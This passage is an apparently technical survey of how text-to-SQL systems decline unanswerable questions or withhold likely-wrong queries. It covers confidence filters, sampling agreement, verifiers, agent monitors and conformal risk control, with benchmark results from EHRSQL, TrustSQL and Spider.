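*ProbGate at EHRSQL 2024* (Kim, Han and Kim, 2024) describes the entry that came third in the shared task on hospital records. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 4,674 answerable training questions and had it write a query for every test question. For each query, their software averaged the ten lowest token log-probabilities, excluding SQL keywords. It declined a fixed number of queries with the lowest averages, then ran the rest and declined any that caused an error.

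| System | RS(0) | RS(10) | Wrong outputs among 1,167 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.5 | −191.3 | 309 |
| Lowest 450 declined | 79.4 | 66.6 | 15 |
| Lowest 450 declined, errors declined | 79.8 | 72.1 | 9 |
| Lowest 425 declined, errors declined | 81.9 | 74.2 | 9 |

The last column follows from the difference between the two scores. By the same arithmetic, declining the lowest 450 prevented 294 wrong outputs and lost 156 of the 858 correct answers, which is a good tradeoff for a hospital.

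As with the winning entry, a live system would probably gain less, because Kim and colleagues chose the cutoff using scores from the test set itself. A live system would need a fixed probability threshold, set on past questions. The method also depended on fine-tuning, since without it GPT-3.5 Turbo's log-probabilities hardly differed between answerable and unanswerable questions.

On the development questions, the filter still did much better than a separate classifier for unanswerable questions, with an RS(10) of 75.8 compared with 27.9 for the best classifier. The researchers attribute the classifier's low score partly to differences between the training questions and the later ones.

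### New databases and new query structures

Somov and Tutubalina tested token confidence on questions that differed from the training data. They fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and prompted GPT-4 with examples. They scored each query by its highest token entropy. For GPT-4, whose full probabilities were not available, they used the average log-probability instead. They then fitted two bell curves to the scores, one for correct queries and one for errors, and rejected each query whose score fitted the error curve better.

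The next table is derived from their results. Each cell gives the share of wrong queries that the filter rejected, then the share of correct queries that it rejected.

| Test questions | T5-large | T5-3B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, similar to training | 71% / 5% | 92% / 12% | 79% / 19% |
| New databases | 80% / 34% | 82% / 63% | 98% / 75% |
| New query structures | 62% / 67% | 61% / 45% | 87% / 98% |
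| Longer queries | 83% / 83% | 85% / 60% | 85% / 96% |

The filter worked well on the hospital questions. On new databases, however, it reduced GPT-4's correct answers from 76.5% of all questions to 18.8%. On new query structures, it reduced them from 86% to 1.4% and did worse than random rejection, because it rejected correct queries more often than wrong ones. The researchers had fitted the filter on half of the new test questions, so a team without labelled questions from its new database could get even worse results.

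Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate, but how much it helped depended on the model. The table gives Brier scores averaged over the four test sets (lower is better). The last column gives the score for a constant estimate equal to the model's accuracy on each test set.

| Model | Before | After isotonic regression | Constant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
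| GPT-4 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3, partly fine-tuned | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

For this version of Llama, the corrected confidence was only slightly more informative than the constant. Recalibration also can't fix a poor ranking, so it would not have recovered many of the correct queries that the filter rejected.

On the hospital questions, the filter was more likely to detect a query for an unanswerable question than a wrong query for an answerable one. Song and colleagues found a similar gap using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good case gets a better score than a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average token entropy reached 0.947 for separating answerable from unanswerable questions, but only 0.565 for separating GPT-4o-mini's right answers from its wrong ones. One reason may be that an unanswerable question is unlike anything in the training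 data, whereas a wrong query for an ordinary question can look familiar. Token confidence is therefore more useful as a backup for the gate than as a test of whether the SQL is correct.

### Agreement among sampled queries

A system can also measure doubt by having the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness. It runs the queries and compares their results:

agreement = (samples with the same result as the displayed answer) / (all samples)

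Suppose five queries sampled for the Northern Symphony question return 2282, 2282, 2282, 2 and 1141. If the system displays 2282, the agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Two queries agree if their results match, even if their SQL differs.

Liu and colleagues draw 50 samples, display the most common result and use its share of the samples as the confidence score. If a system displays its first sample instead, the largest group's share can mislead, because the displayed answer may not belong to that group. If the first sample had returned 2, the displayed answer would have an agreement of 0.2, while the largest group would still have 0.6.

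*ReToolSQL* (2026) justifies the method on the grounds that wrong queries tend to produce many different results, while correct ones converge on the same result. Its software also discards samples with an empty result, which is risky because "none" is the correct answer to some questions.

In a strict version of this check, the system declines unless all samples agree. Lee and colleagues tried it with five samples from GPT-3.5. On answerable questions about flights, university courses and hospital records, wrong answers fell from about 18% to 2–3%, but correct answers also fell, from 82% to 35–50%. On Spider, correct answers fell from 55% to 5%. The scores imply that the system declined about 97% of the unanswerable questions, but on Spider it declined nearly as large a share of the answerable ones.

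Checking agreement between queries doesn't require token probabilities, so it suits closed models, but the system has to write and run several queries. Dave and colleagues recommend it where reliability matters more than cost. For closed models where running every sampled query is too expensive, they suggest comparing the tables and columns the queries use.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

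Agreement shows whether a model is consistent, not whether it is right. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give an illustrative case. A user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A query on the table's location column returns 2, but the true answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and now record the state at the start of each site's identifier.

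Any sample based on the schema alone is likely to use the location column. All five samples may then return 2, with an agreement of 1.0, and drawing 50 would not help. The same could happen with the hall capacity question, where every sample might use the attendance column. Xu and colleagues found that repeated sampling seldom produced the reading a model had left out, which suggests that this problem is common.

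Venkat and Anjali measured how much agreement helps a recent model, GPT-5.1. On Spider's 1,034 development questions, their system displayed an answer without a warning if at least four of five samples agreed and no other check found a problem. Of the answers displayed this way, 95.7% were correct, compared with 92.6% of all answers, so the error rate fell only from 7.4% to 4.3%. Agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.749.

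The AUROC rose to 0.837 when the researchers asked GPT-5.1 how likely its answer was to be right and averaged its reply with the agreement score. Comparing the answer with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved the ranking. Language models judged whether answers were correct in this study, and the self-assessment helped less when an answer had to match the reference result exactly to count as correct.

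Neither remedy can supply a fact missing from the models' inputs. In the chemical example, a count of empty cells in the location column would probably have revealed the problem. If the error comes from an unwritten business definition, someone has to write the definition down.

### Checking the query against the question

A verifier checks whether a finished query matches the question, without comparing it to a reference query. Alrashed and colleagues tested three verifiers, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

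- **Direct critique** gives a language model the question, the schema and the query, and asks whether the query is correct. This method comes from TrustSQL.
- **Round-trip critique** has a model translate the query back into a question without seeing the original. A second call rates how well the two questions match, from 1 to 5, and the system rejects anything below 4. For the hall capacity query, the translation might be "What is the average attendance of the shows?", which leaves out capacity.
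- **Synthetic execution** has a model invent an answer and a few rows of data for which that answer would be correct. The software runs the query on those rows and rejects it if the result differs. If the invented data include shows by several orchestras, a query without the WHERE line returns too high a total.

The researchers tested the verifiers on reference queries and on queries written by a strong parser for Spider, BIRD and a smaller benchmark, KaggleDBQA. They then used the verifiers to decide which of the parser's answers to return.

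| Verifier | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected | Coverage | Accuracy of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 73.0% |
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% | 89.5% | 76.4% |
| Round-trip critique | 65.8% | 15.8% | 82.5% | 76.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% | 72.2% | 79.5% |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% | 59.2% | 83.1% |

Direct critique accepted more than three quarters of the wrong queries. Combining round-trip critique with synthetic execution helped because their mistakes were largely independent. Together they accepted 40.2% of the wrong queries, close to the 39.2% expected if their mistakes were fully independent.

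Requiring all three to accept prevents 17 wrong answers per 100 questions but loses about 24 correct ones, so it raises the score only if the penalty c is above 1.4. At c = 1 the score falls from 46 to 39, and at c = 2 it rises from 19 to 29. At c = 10 it rises from about −197 to −51, which is still worse than the score of 0 for declining all of these questions.

Mistakes in the benchmarks make the verifiers look worse than they are. After checking a sample of rejected reference queries by hand, the researchers estimated that synthetic execution rejects about 4% of correct queries but still accepts about 41% of wrong ones. The wrong queries it accepted often left out a requested column or loosened a condition, for example by replacing AND with OR.

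The verifiers are also slow. Direct critique took 8 seconds on average, round-trip critique 41 and synthetic execution 51. The benchmarks contain no deliberately unanswerable questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well these methods would detect a missing column. A model that mistakes attendance for capacity could make the same mistake when it invents test data.

### Monitoring an agent's record

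An agent writes a query, looks at the result and may try several more before it answers. The record of these steps contains evidence that a single query lacks, such as error messages, empty results and changes of approach. Song and colleagues built Sentinel to use this evidence without changing the agent.

Sentinel consists of two small text classifiers. One estimates the probability that the question is answerable, and the other the probability that the agent's answer will be correct. To train them, the researchers cut each past record into snapshots, one before the first step and one after each later step, and labelled every snapshot with the eventual outcome. Sentinel can stop the agent at three points:

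1. Before the first step, it declines if the question looks unanswerable. The threshold allows at most 0.5% false refusals on a separate set of questions, and the software repeats this check after every step.
2. During the run, it can stop the agent if a correct answer has become too unlikely.
3. At delivery, it withholds the answer if the calibrated probability of being correct is below the bar from Chow's rule.

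The researchers tested five agents on about 2,100 held-out questions about hospital records. No question template appeared in both the training and the test data. In the table, a perfect score is 1, and declining every question scores 0.03. The last column is the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

| Agent | Accuracy without Sentinel | RS(1) without | RS(1) with | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
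| GPT-4o | 54% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 31% | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 22% | −0.46 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9% | −0.46 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

With GPT-4o at c = 1, coverage fell from 84% to 55%, and the accuracy of the delivered answers rose from 54% to 69%. Per 100 questions, Sentinel prevented about 22 wrong answers and lost about seven correct ones. This ratio is much better than the combined verifiers achieved, but Sentinel was tested on different questions and started from a weaker baseline.

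At c = 9, GPT-4o alone scored −3.02. Sentinel raised the score to 0.03 by declining nearly every question, because only three held-out questions had an estimate above 0.9. This avoided serious harm, but a program that always declines would have earned the same score without running an agent.

Stopping GPT-4o partway through a run saved 13% of its steps at c = 1 without lowering the score. At c = 4 and c = 9 it saved 42%, but mostly on runs whose answers Sentinel would have withheld anyway.

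GPT-4o's lead over declining every question almost disappears under exact matching. Only 52% of the answers it delivered at c = 1 were correct by that standard, compared with 69% under the looser one, which used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In a sample of difficult cases where two human raters agreed with each other, the judge disagreed with them 26% of the time, though it both accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones.

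### What the first check learns

Sentinel's first check runs before the agent starts and doesn't receive the schema, so it can't compare the question with the database. It can only learn which questions tend to be unanswerable for this particular hospital, which gives it the same uses and limits as a list of forbidden topics.

Song and colleagues' own tests suggest that Sentinel relies heavily on how questions are worded. The unanswerable training questions came from about 16 short templates, with a median length of 17 characters, while the answerable ones came from about 100 templates written as full questions. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.955. For GPT-4o, Sentinel's classifier reached 0.988 from the question alone and 0.981 with the complete record, so including the agent's work did not improve the result. The phrase filter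 that Yang and colleagues built for the same benchmark exploited a similar weakness.

The test also gives only a rough estimate of how often this check would miss an unanswerable question, because only 60 of the held-out questions were unanswerable. If it caught 54 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%, and the range would be wider because many of the questions share a template. With so few unanswerable questions, the check also contributed little to the overall scores, so the improvement at c = 1 is mostly evidence for the delivery check. When given the full record instead of the question alone, that classifier's AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.762 for GPT-4o and from 0.742 to 0.920 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

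The agents are old and weak by current standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nearly half of its answers here were wrong. A stronger agent should give more answers that clear a strict threshold, but its remaining errors may be harder to detect. Sentinel separated right from wrong answers best for the two least accurate agents, whose records contained many errors and hasty answers. Song and colleagues warn that this signal may weaken as agents improve. A team that changes its agent would also have to collect new records and retrain both classifiers.

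## Methods that guarantee a limit on wrong answers

Two families of methods guarantee that wrong answers stay within a chosen limit, whereas checks on a finished query only reduce their number. The first family answers only questions that it can translate with certainty. The second uses a sample of labelled questions to set a confidence threshold that keeps the average error rate within the limit. Each guarantee depends on assumptions that can fail in practice.

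### Matching every word to the database

Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003), in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, describe PRECISE, a parser that declines a question unless it can account for every word. PRECISE builds its own lexicon from the names of tables and columns, the stored values and a general list of synonyms. It calls a question "semantically tractable" if the words fit the database under these rules:

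- Every word belongs to exactly one matched word or phrase, apart from words such as "the".
- Each of these matches a different table, column or value.
- Each column named in the question goes with a value, and each table goes with a column or value. The paired words must also belong together grammatically.
- The question contains a word such as "what" or "which".

PRECISE can resolve the ambiguous word "HP" in the question "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" The jobs table has columns for description, platform and company. "HP" can be a platform or a company, but "Unix" can only be a platform, and "system" is a synonym for platform. Each column can take only one value, so "HP" must be the company. If two different queries remain possible, PRECISE asks the user to choose.

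Under these rules, PRECISE would decline the hall capacity question because "capacity" matches nothing in the database. It would also decline the Lakeside Orchestra question, which a gate that checks only the schema would accept.

Popescu and colleagues proved that PRECISE finds every valid match for a tractable question and no invalid ones, provided that the lexicon and the grammatical analysis are correct. If the lexicon wrongly listed "capacity" as a synonym of "attendance", PRECISE could return average attendance for the hall capacity question without violating the theorem. Grammatical analysis also produces errors. In *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues lightly retrained the grammar component to overcome them.

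In tests with several hundred questions per database, PRECISE answered 97% of the questions about restaurants, 88% of those about jobs and 77.5% of those about US geography. All of its queries were correct. It also made no errors on 70 new questions per database, while the precision of a learned parser dropped by 5.6% on average. It declined a question about the population density of major cities because the database records density only for states. It declined some others because they needed database functions that PRECISE didn't yet support.

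These databases were simple. In a company schema with hundreds of abbreviated column names, more words would match several columns or none, so coverage would probably be lower.

### Answering only when all consistent parsers agree

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies a similar principle to a parser that learns from examples. The method considers every parser in a chosen family that fits all the training data. It answers only if they all give the same output.

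In the simplest version, a parser is a dictionary that assigns each word zero or more symbols, and its output is the collection of symbols for all the words. Suppose there are three training examples.

| Phrase | Output |
|---|---|
| cities in Iowa | city, IA |
| cities in Ohio | city, OH |
| area of Iowa | area, IA |

Four dictionaries fit these examples. In all four, "Iowa" produces IA and "Ohio" produces OH, but the symbol "city" could come from "cities" or "in", and the symbol "area" from "area" or "of". For "area of Ohio", all four dictionaries give "area, OH", so the system answers. For "area in Ohio", they give four different outputs, one of which is "area, city, OH", so the system declines, even though people would understand the phrase.

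The guarantee assumes that the family contains the correct parser and that the training outputs are right. The correct parser then fits the training data, so it is one of the parsers that must agree, and any unanimous output is correct. This holds even for new questions that don't resemble the training questions, including ones chosen by an adversary. The method doesn't have to check every parser, since comparing two suitably random ones is enough with probability 1.

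Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. It produced a complete query for 59% of the test questions and made no errors. The best parser of the time had 91.1% precision and recall. The researchers acknowledge that real questions violate their assumptions. For example, "largest" needs different symbols in "largest river" and "largest city", so they had to use pairs of words instead of single words. The proof therefore doesn't fully explain the perfect precision in the test.

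The rule is hard to apply to a large language model because so many settings of its weights fit the same training data that they would rarely all agree on a new question. Agreement among several samples from one model is a much weaker condition and doesn't provide the same guarantee.

### Fixed question forms that the user confirms

Another method is to restrict the system to questions whose form was prepared in advance. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, describes such a system, which sales staff used for about two years. A language model could influence which question the system answered, but not the value it returned.

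1. The language model helps the user complete the request, for example by asking for a city or a date.
2. Ordinary software compares the details with a few thousand question templates, each with blanks for items such as a product or a store.
3. If a template fits, the system shows the user the completed question and asks for confirmation.
4. After the user confirms, a fixed program turns the template into SQL and the database computes the answer.
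5. If no template fits, the system suggests similar questions that it can answer.

Wu calls this "structural abstention". The system needs no confidence score to decline an unanswerable question, because no template can express it. If a user of the concert database requests hall capacity, the system might ask, "Do you want the average attendance at all shows?" The user can say no before seeing a number.

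Templates can also reveal a problem that a generated query would hide. In Wu's example, a store can belong to two sales categories, so if a user asks for sales across both, adding the two totals counts some stores twice. Because the software has no template for this combination, it asks the user to choose one category.

The guarantee holds only if the templates are correct and users read the confirmation carefully. A faulty template gives a wrong answer to everyone who uses it, without any warning. Wu recommends the design only if users can't check the SQL, their questions fall into a few recurring forms, and errors do more harm than refusals. The design would get in the way of an analyst exploring new data.

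Little evidence supports the design. Wu reports no accuracy or coverage figures, and the team never counted how often the system answered, asked for more detail or declined. The team eventually moved to an agent that wrote its own SQL, which handled a wider range of questions but lacked the guarantee.

### What certainty costs in coverage

The reliability score shows roughly when certainty is worth the lost coverage. On 100 answerable questions, a parser that answers all of them and gets 93 right scores 93 − 7c, where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. A system that never makes a mistake scores one point for each question it answers. At PRECISE's lowest coverage, 77.5%, such a system scores higher than the parser if c is above 2.2. At the unanimity method's 59% coverage, c must be above 4.9. These coverage figures come from old and fairly easy questions, so the penalty needed to justify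 lower coverage could be much higher for a current company database.

### Conformal risk control

Statistical methods can work with any parser and any confidence score. One of them, conformal risk control, uses labelled questions to choose the threshold below which the system declines.

1. The team collects calibration questions that it didn't use to train the system. Suppose there are 199.
2. The system answers all of them, and the team records a confidence score for each answer, such as the agreement among sampled queries, and whether the answer is correct.
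3. For any threshold, the loss on a question is 1 if the system would return a wrong answer and 0 if it would return a correct answer or decline.
4. The team sets a limit a, say 10%, and picks the lowest threshold for which

(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a

Here n is the number of calibration questions and w is the number of wrong answers at that threshold. The extra 1 in the numerator counts one future question as wrong, to allow for the limited sample. In this invented example, w must be at most 19.

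| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (w + 1) / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 44 | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 27 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 140 | 19 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 120 | 12 | 6.5% |

The system should use a threshold of 0.6, which limits the probability that it returns a wrong answer to a new question to at most 10%. This holds even if the scores aren't calibrated probabilities, though poor scores make the system decline more often. A limit of 10% requires at least nine calibration questions, and a limit of 1% at least 99.

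The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds if they are all drawn at random from the same stream of questions. The limit applies to an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so the system could meet it and still be wrong half the time on a rare type of question.

### Wrong answers among those the system gives

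In the example, the 19 wrong answers are 9.5% of all 199 questions but 13.6% of the 140 the system answered. Users see only the answers, so they may care more about the second figure, called the selective risk.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, examines methods that limit this risk. The simplest one starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates an upper estimate of the error rate among answered questions:

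observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / (2k))

Here k is the number of calibration questions answered and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The method stops when the estimate exceeds the limit and keeps the last threshold that passed. With δ = 0.1 and a limit of 10%, even a system with no wrong answers would need 150 answered calibration questions to pass. With a second formula, which also uses the variance of the errors, it would need 71.

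Some refusals are unavoidable whatever the method. Let m be the error rate when the system answers everything, a the limit on errors among its answers, and p the share of questions it answers. Wrong answers to answered questions make up at most a × p of all questions. The declined questions make up 1 − p, and at most all of them would have received wrong answers. Therefore

m ≤ a × p + (1 − p)

and the share declined must satisfy

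1 − p ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a)

In the first section's example, ten of every 100 questions are unanswerable and the parser gets 93% of the others right, so m is about 0.163. To keep errors at or below 5% of its answers, the system must decline at least 12% of the questions. Declining 12% is enough only if the system would have answered all of those questions wrongly.

Real checks fall well short of this ideal. The three combined verifiers in the previous section reduced the error rate among returned answers from 27% to 16.9%. The formula gives a minimum decline rate of 12% for that reduction, but the verifiers declined 41%.

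Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit on tasks such as extracting names and answering general questions. For strict limits, the best of three methods could certify only 80 combinations, mainly because the models' error rates were far above the limits. A team should therefore estimate m first and check whether the minimum share of refusals is acceptable.

### Guaranteeing the choice of tables and columns

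*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method, conformal prediction, to an earlier step, in which a language model lists the tables and columns that the question needs before a parser writes SQL. The method tries to detect the first wrong token in this list, which the researchers call a branching point.

The model's own token probabilities were close to 1 for right and wrong choices alike, so the researchers trained small classifiers on its internal states. Each classifier can output "correct", "branching point" or both, and is calibrated so that its output includes the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α. Combining five classifiers by vote weakens the guarantee to 1 − 2α, or 80% for α = 0.1. If the result includes "branching point", the system abstains or asks a person.

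On BIRD's development questions, the model alone listed exactly the right tables for 79.7% of questions. With the detector, it abstained on 32% and was right on 98.9% of the rest. The minimum-refusal formula gives 19% for this improvement, so the system refused 13 percentage points more than necessary, a moderate excess. For columns, the system abstained on about 36% of questions and was right on 97.4% of the rest.

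The guarantee is narrower than these results suggest. It holds on average over all tokens, and very few tokens are branching points, so the theorem alone doesn't ensure that the detector finds 80% of the branching points. In the experiments, it did find more than that. The guarantee also covers only the list of tables and columns. When the researchers gave two parsers perfect lists, only about 66% of the parsers' queries on BIRD returned the right result. Current parsers would do better, but a correct list can't prevent a mistake such as a missing WHERE clause.

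Questions about missing columns are also a problem, because no correct list exists for them. The software lets the model write only names from the schema, so for the hall capacity question it would have to choose one of those, probably attendance. The benchmarks used for calibration contain almost no such questions.

### When the correctness labels are wrong

Conformal risk control limits how often a system gives answers that the calibration labels mark as wrong, so the limit doesn't cover errors that the labels miss. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* with 508 rephrased Spider questions and four models specialized in SQL. The confidence score was the agreement among 50 sampled queries. The researchers used half of the questions to set the threshold for a 10% limit and measured the risk on the other half.

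They labelled the answers in two ways. The usual method compares results on the one database that comes with the benchmark. A stricter method, the test suite, also compares them on 24 to 59 artificial databases with the same schema. Two SQL experts then judged the answers of two models without knowing the other labels. The table shows wrong answers as a share of all questions, for thresholds set with the usual labels.

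| Model | One database | Test suite | SQL experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

By the usual labels, the guarantee held almost exactly. By the experts' judgement, the risk was nearly twice the limit.

Testing on one database can miss errors because different queries can return the same result by chance. In the concert database, for example, counting the orchestras gives the same number as counting the shows in 2025. Adding one more show in 2025 would make the two results differ, and the test suite's extra databases work in the same way. Liu and colleagues measured how often such errors go unnoticed by making single changes to reference queries, such as dropping a condition. Of the 832 changed queries that gave a different result from the reference query on at least one database in the suite, 7% gave the same result on the original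 database.

Many of the test suite's mistakes come from errors in the reference queries. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward, but the reference query searches for the name in lower case and finds nothing, so the suite marks a model wrong for returning the right number. Another reference query looks for the car with the best fuel economy but sorts the numbers as text, which puts the wrong car first. The suite can also reject a reasonable reading of a vague question, or a query that fails only on artificial data no real database would contain.

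The experts judged only about 37% of the answers that the suite rejected to be wrong. They also judged 17.7% of the accepted answers from XiYan-32B and 15.1% of those from Kwai-32B to be wrong. An answer that repeats a mistake in the reference query passes on every database. The researchers estimate from a separate expert review that 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference query.

The expert figures come from one benchmark and one run of each of two models, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. The two experts agreed on whether an answer was correct in 97.9% of cases, so disagreement between them is unlikely to explain the gap. A team that needs a reliable limit should have people check the answers in its calibration set, including those that match the reference result.

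### When calibration contains no unanswerable questions

A limit set only on answerable questions doesn't cover unanswerable ones. Let u be the share of users' questions that are unanswerable and g the share of those that still get an answer. If the limit a holds for answerable questions, the overall risk can be as high as

(1 − u) × a + u × g

With a = 10% and u = 10%, this comes to 14% if the threshold stops half of the unanswerable questions, and 19% if it stops none. A threshold on agreement between sampled queries may stop few of them, because all the queries can use the same wrong column.

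To make the limit cover unanswerable questions, a team can include them in the calibration set and assign a loss of 1 to any query the system produces for them. Their share of the set should match their share of users' questions. If the team doesn't know that share, it can calibrate on answerable and unanswerable questions separately and use the stricter of the two thresholds. The limit then applies to each kind of question, so it holds for any mixture.

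Even then, the unanswerable questions in the calibration set must resemble the ones that users will ask. In Kotte's experiments, wrong answers exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases when a threshold from one dataset was used on another, and adjusting the threshold during use didn't fix this. Users can always ask for something missing that no calibration question covered. PRECISE and systems with fixed question forms don't need examples of such requests, because they decline anything they can't match.

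## Putting the checks together and replying to the user

No single check catches every unanswerable question and every wrong query, so a working system usually combines several. In a pipeline, a gate judges whether the question is answerable, a parser writes the query, and an error check decides whether to deliver the result. A unified system uses one model for all of this work, and the model returns either SQL or a refusal. A team can measure and replace each part of a pipeline separately, and can see from the log which check declined a question. A unified system needs fewer model calls, and it can use problems that come up while writing the query to help judge whether the question is answerable.

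### How errors add up across stages

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, 100 of them unanswerable. The gate stops 80% of the unanswerable questions and 5% of the answerable ones. The parser gets 93% of answerable questions right. The error check then stops 60% of wrong queries and 10% of correct ones.

| System | Right answers | Wrong answers | RS(1) | RS(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser alone | 837 | 163 | 67 | −79 |
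| Gate and parser | 795 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Gate, parser and error check | 716 | 32 | 78 | 49 |

The gate removes 83 wrong answers and 42 right ones. The error check removes another 48 wrong answers but also 79 right ones, so it raises the score only if the penalty c is above about 1.4.

The two checks let through 95% and 90% of the right answers, so users get 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the parser's right answers. Only 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of unanswerable questions get an answer, but this figure assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both checks fail to distinguish attendance from hall capacity, all of the 20% that pass the gate could also pass the error check.

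TrustSQL's results suggest that the overlap between the two checks' mistakes can be modest. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o for both checks on 2,470 unanswerable questions from four datasets. The gate alone let through 144 of them, and the error check alone let through 169. Together they let through 15, compared with the roughly 10 expected if their mistakes were independent.

### TrustSQL's comparison in 2024

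The TrustSQL experiments tested 14 methods on each of the four datasets. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, so a system that declined everything scored 50. The table shows RS(10) for some of the methods.

| Method | Flights (ATIS) | University courses (Advising) | Hospital records (EHRSQL) | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and parser | −2.5 | −3.2 | −48.0 | −126.5 |
| Gate, parser and error check | 51.4 | 45.8 | 46.7 | −41.5 |
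| One model, five samples must agree | 41.0 | 40.2 | 45.0 | 29.8 |
| T5 with a distance check | −9.1 | −315.3 | 14.1 | 50.1 |

Only two of the 56 results beat declining every question. On ATIS, the full pipeline scored 51.4 because its error check cut wrong outputs from 87 to 3, though it also cut correct answers from 376 to 43, out of 476 answerable questions. On Spider, a T5 model declined any question whose internal representation was too far from the training data. It scored 50.1 by answering one question correctly and declining the other 1,053.

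The full pipeline beat the unified method with five samples on three datasets but did much worse on Spider, whose test databases were all new to the system. On Spider, the gate declined 143 of 527 answerable questions, compared with 19 of 476 on ATIS. The comparison also favours the pipeline, because the pipeline's checks used GPT-4o while the unified method used only GPT-3.5. These models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

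### The EHRSQL 2024 shared task

The shared task on hospital records had 1,167 test questions, 20% of them unanswerable. More than 100 participants applied, and eight teams finished. Lee and colleagues ranked the teams by RS(10), on which a system that declined every question would score 20.

As before, the gap between RS(0) and RS(10), divided by 10, gives each team's share of wrong outputs. For the winner, this is (88.17 − 81.32)/10 = 0.685%, or 8 questions. Its RS(0) of 88.17% corresponds to 1,029 correct answers and correct refusals. The system declined the remaining 130 questions, although they were answerable.

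| Team | Type | Main models | RS(10) | Wrong outputs | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | unified | ChatGPT | 81.32 | 8 | 130 |
| PromptMind | unified | GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude Opus | 74.89 | 9 | 194 |
| ProbGate | unified | ChatGPT | 74.21 | 9 | 202 |
| KU-DMIS | unified | ChatGPT | 59.21 | 15 | 311 |
| AIRI NLP | pipeline | logistic regression, T5-3B | 44.04 | 29 | 334 |
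| LTRC-IIITH | pipeline | two SQLCoder-7B models | 43.70 | 27 | 360 |
| Saama Technologies | pipeline | small classifiers, CodeLlama-7B, ChatGPT | 36.08 | 20 | 526 |
| Project PRIMUS | unified | SQLCoder-7B, not fine-tuned | −713.37 | 849 | 153 |

The top four systems were unified, but this doesn't show which design is better. Their parsers were fine-tuned commercial models, while the pipelines wrote SQL with open models of three to seven billion parameters. The only unified system built on such a small model came last, though its team had not fine-tuned the model. The organizers note that nobody had fully explored pipelines built from large language models.

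The label "unified" is also imprecise. The winner filtered its queries after writing them, ProbGate declined those with low token probabilities, and PromptMind answered only if three models agreed. None of these systems had a separate gate. The pipelines lost most of their points by declining questions they should have answered. Saama's system declined 56% of the answerable questions, although it made fewer errors than the other two pipelines.

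Later work has used the benchmark in ways that are hard to compare with these scores. *MEDIC* (2024) reports only RS(0). *CBR-to-SQL* (2026) uses the same 1,167 test questions but focuses on SQL accuracy rather than abstention. *M3* (2025) tests a tool for querying clinical data in conversation, using a small open model and 100 of the unanswerable questions. The model declined 69. It answered 15 from general knowledge, and for 12 it ran a valid query but misdescribed the result.

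### The same model in different arrangements

A fairer comparison keeps the language model fixed. In *SCARE*, Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,200 questions about hospital records, each with a query that another parser had written. The model had to keep the query, correct it, or label the question ambiguous or unanswerable. The researchers tried several arrangements, including these three:

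| Arrangement | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions recognized | Ambiguous questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gate, then query check | 80% | 93% | 36% |
| Everything in one call | 99% | 71% | 32% |
| Gate's label and reasoning passed on as advice, with retries | 96% | 87% | 39% |

The separate gate recognized the most unanswerable questions but also refused a fifth of the answerable ones. When the gate's output was only a suggestion to the model that made the final decision, the system kept most of the gate's benefit and refused far fewer answerable questions. The trends were similar with four other language models.

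The best arrangement depends on c, the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose that of every 100 questions, five are unanswerable and five are ambiguous, and the parser gets 93% of the rest right. At the measured rates, the separate gate gives about 70 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones, the single call gives 85 right and 8.4 wrong, and the gate as adviser gives 84 right and 6.6 wrong. If correct refusals also count, the adviser scores at least as well as the single call at any penalty, and the separate gate scores higher than the adviser only when c is above about six. These rates come from a test in which half of the supplied queries for answerable questions were wrong, so a team would need to measure its own.

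### What the reply should tell the user

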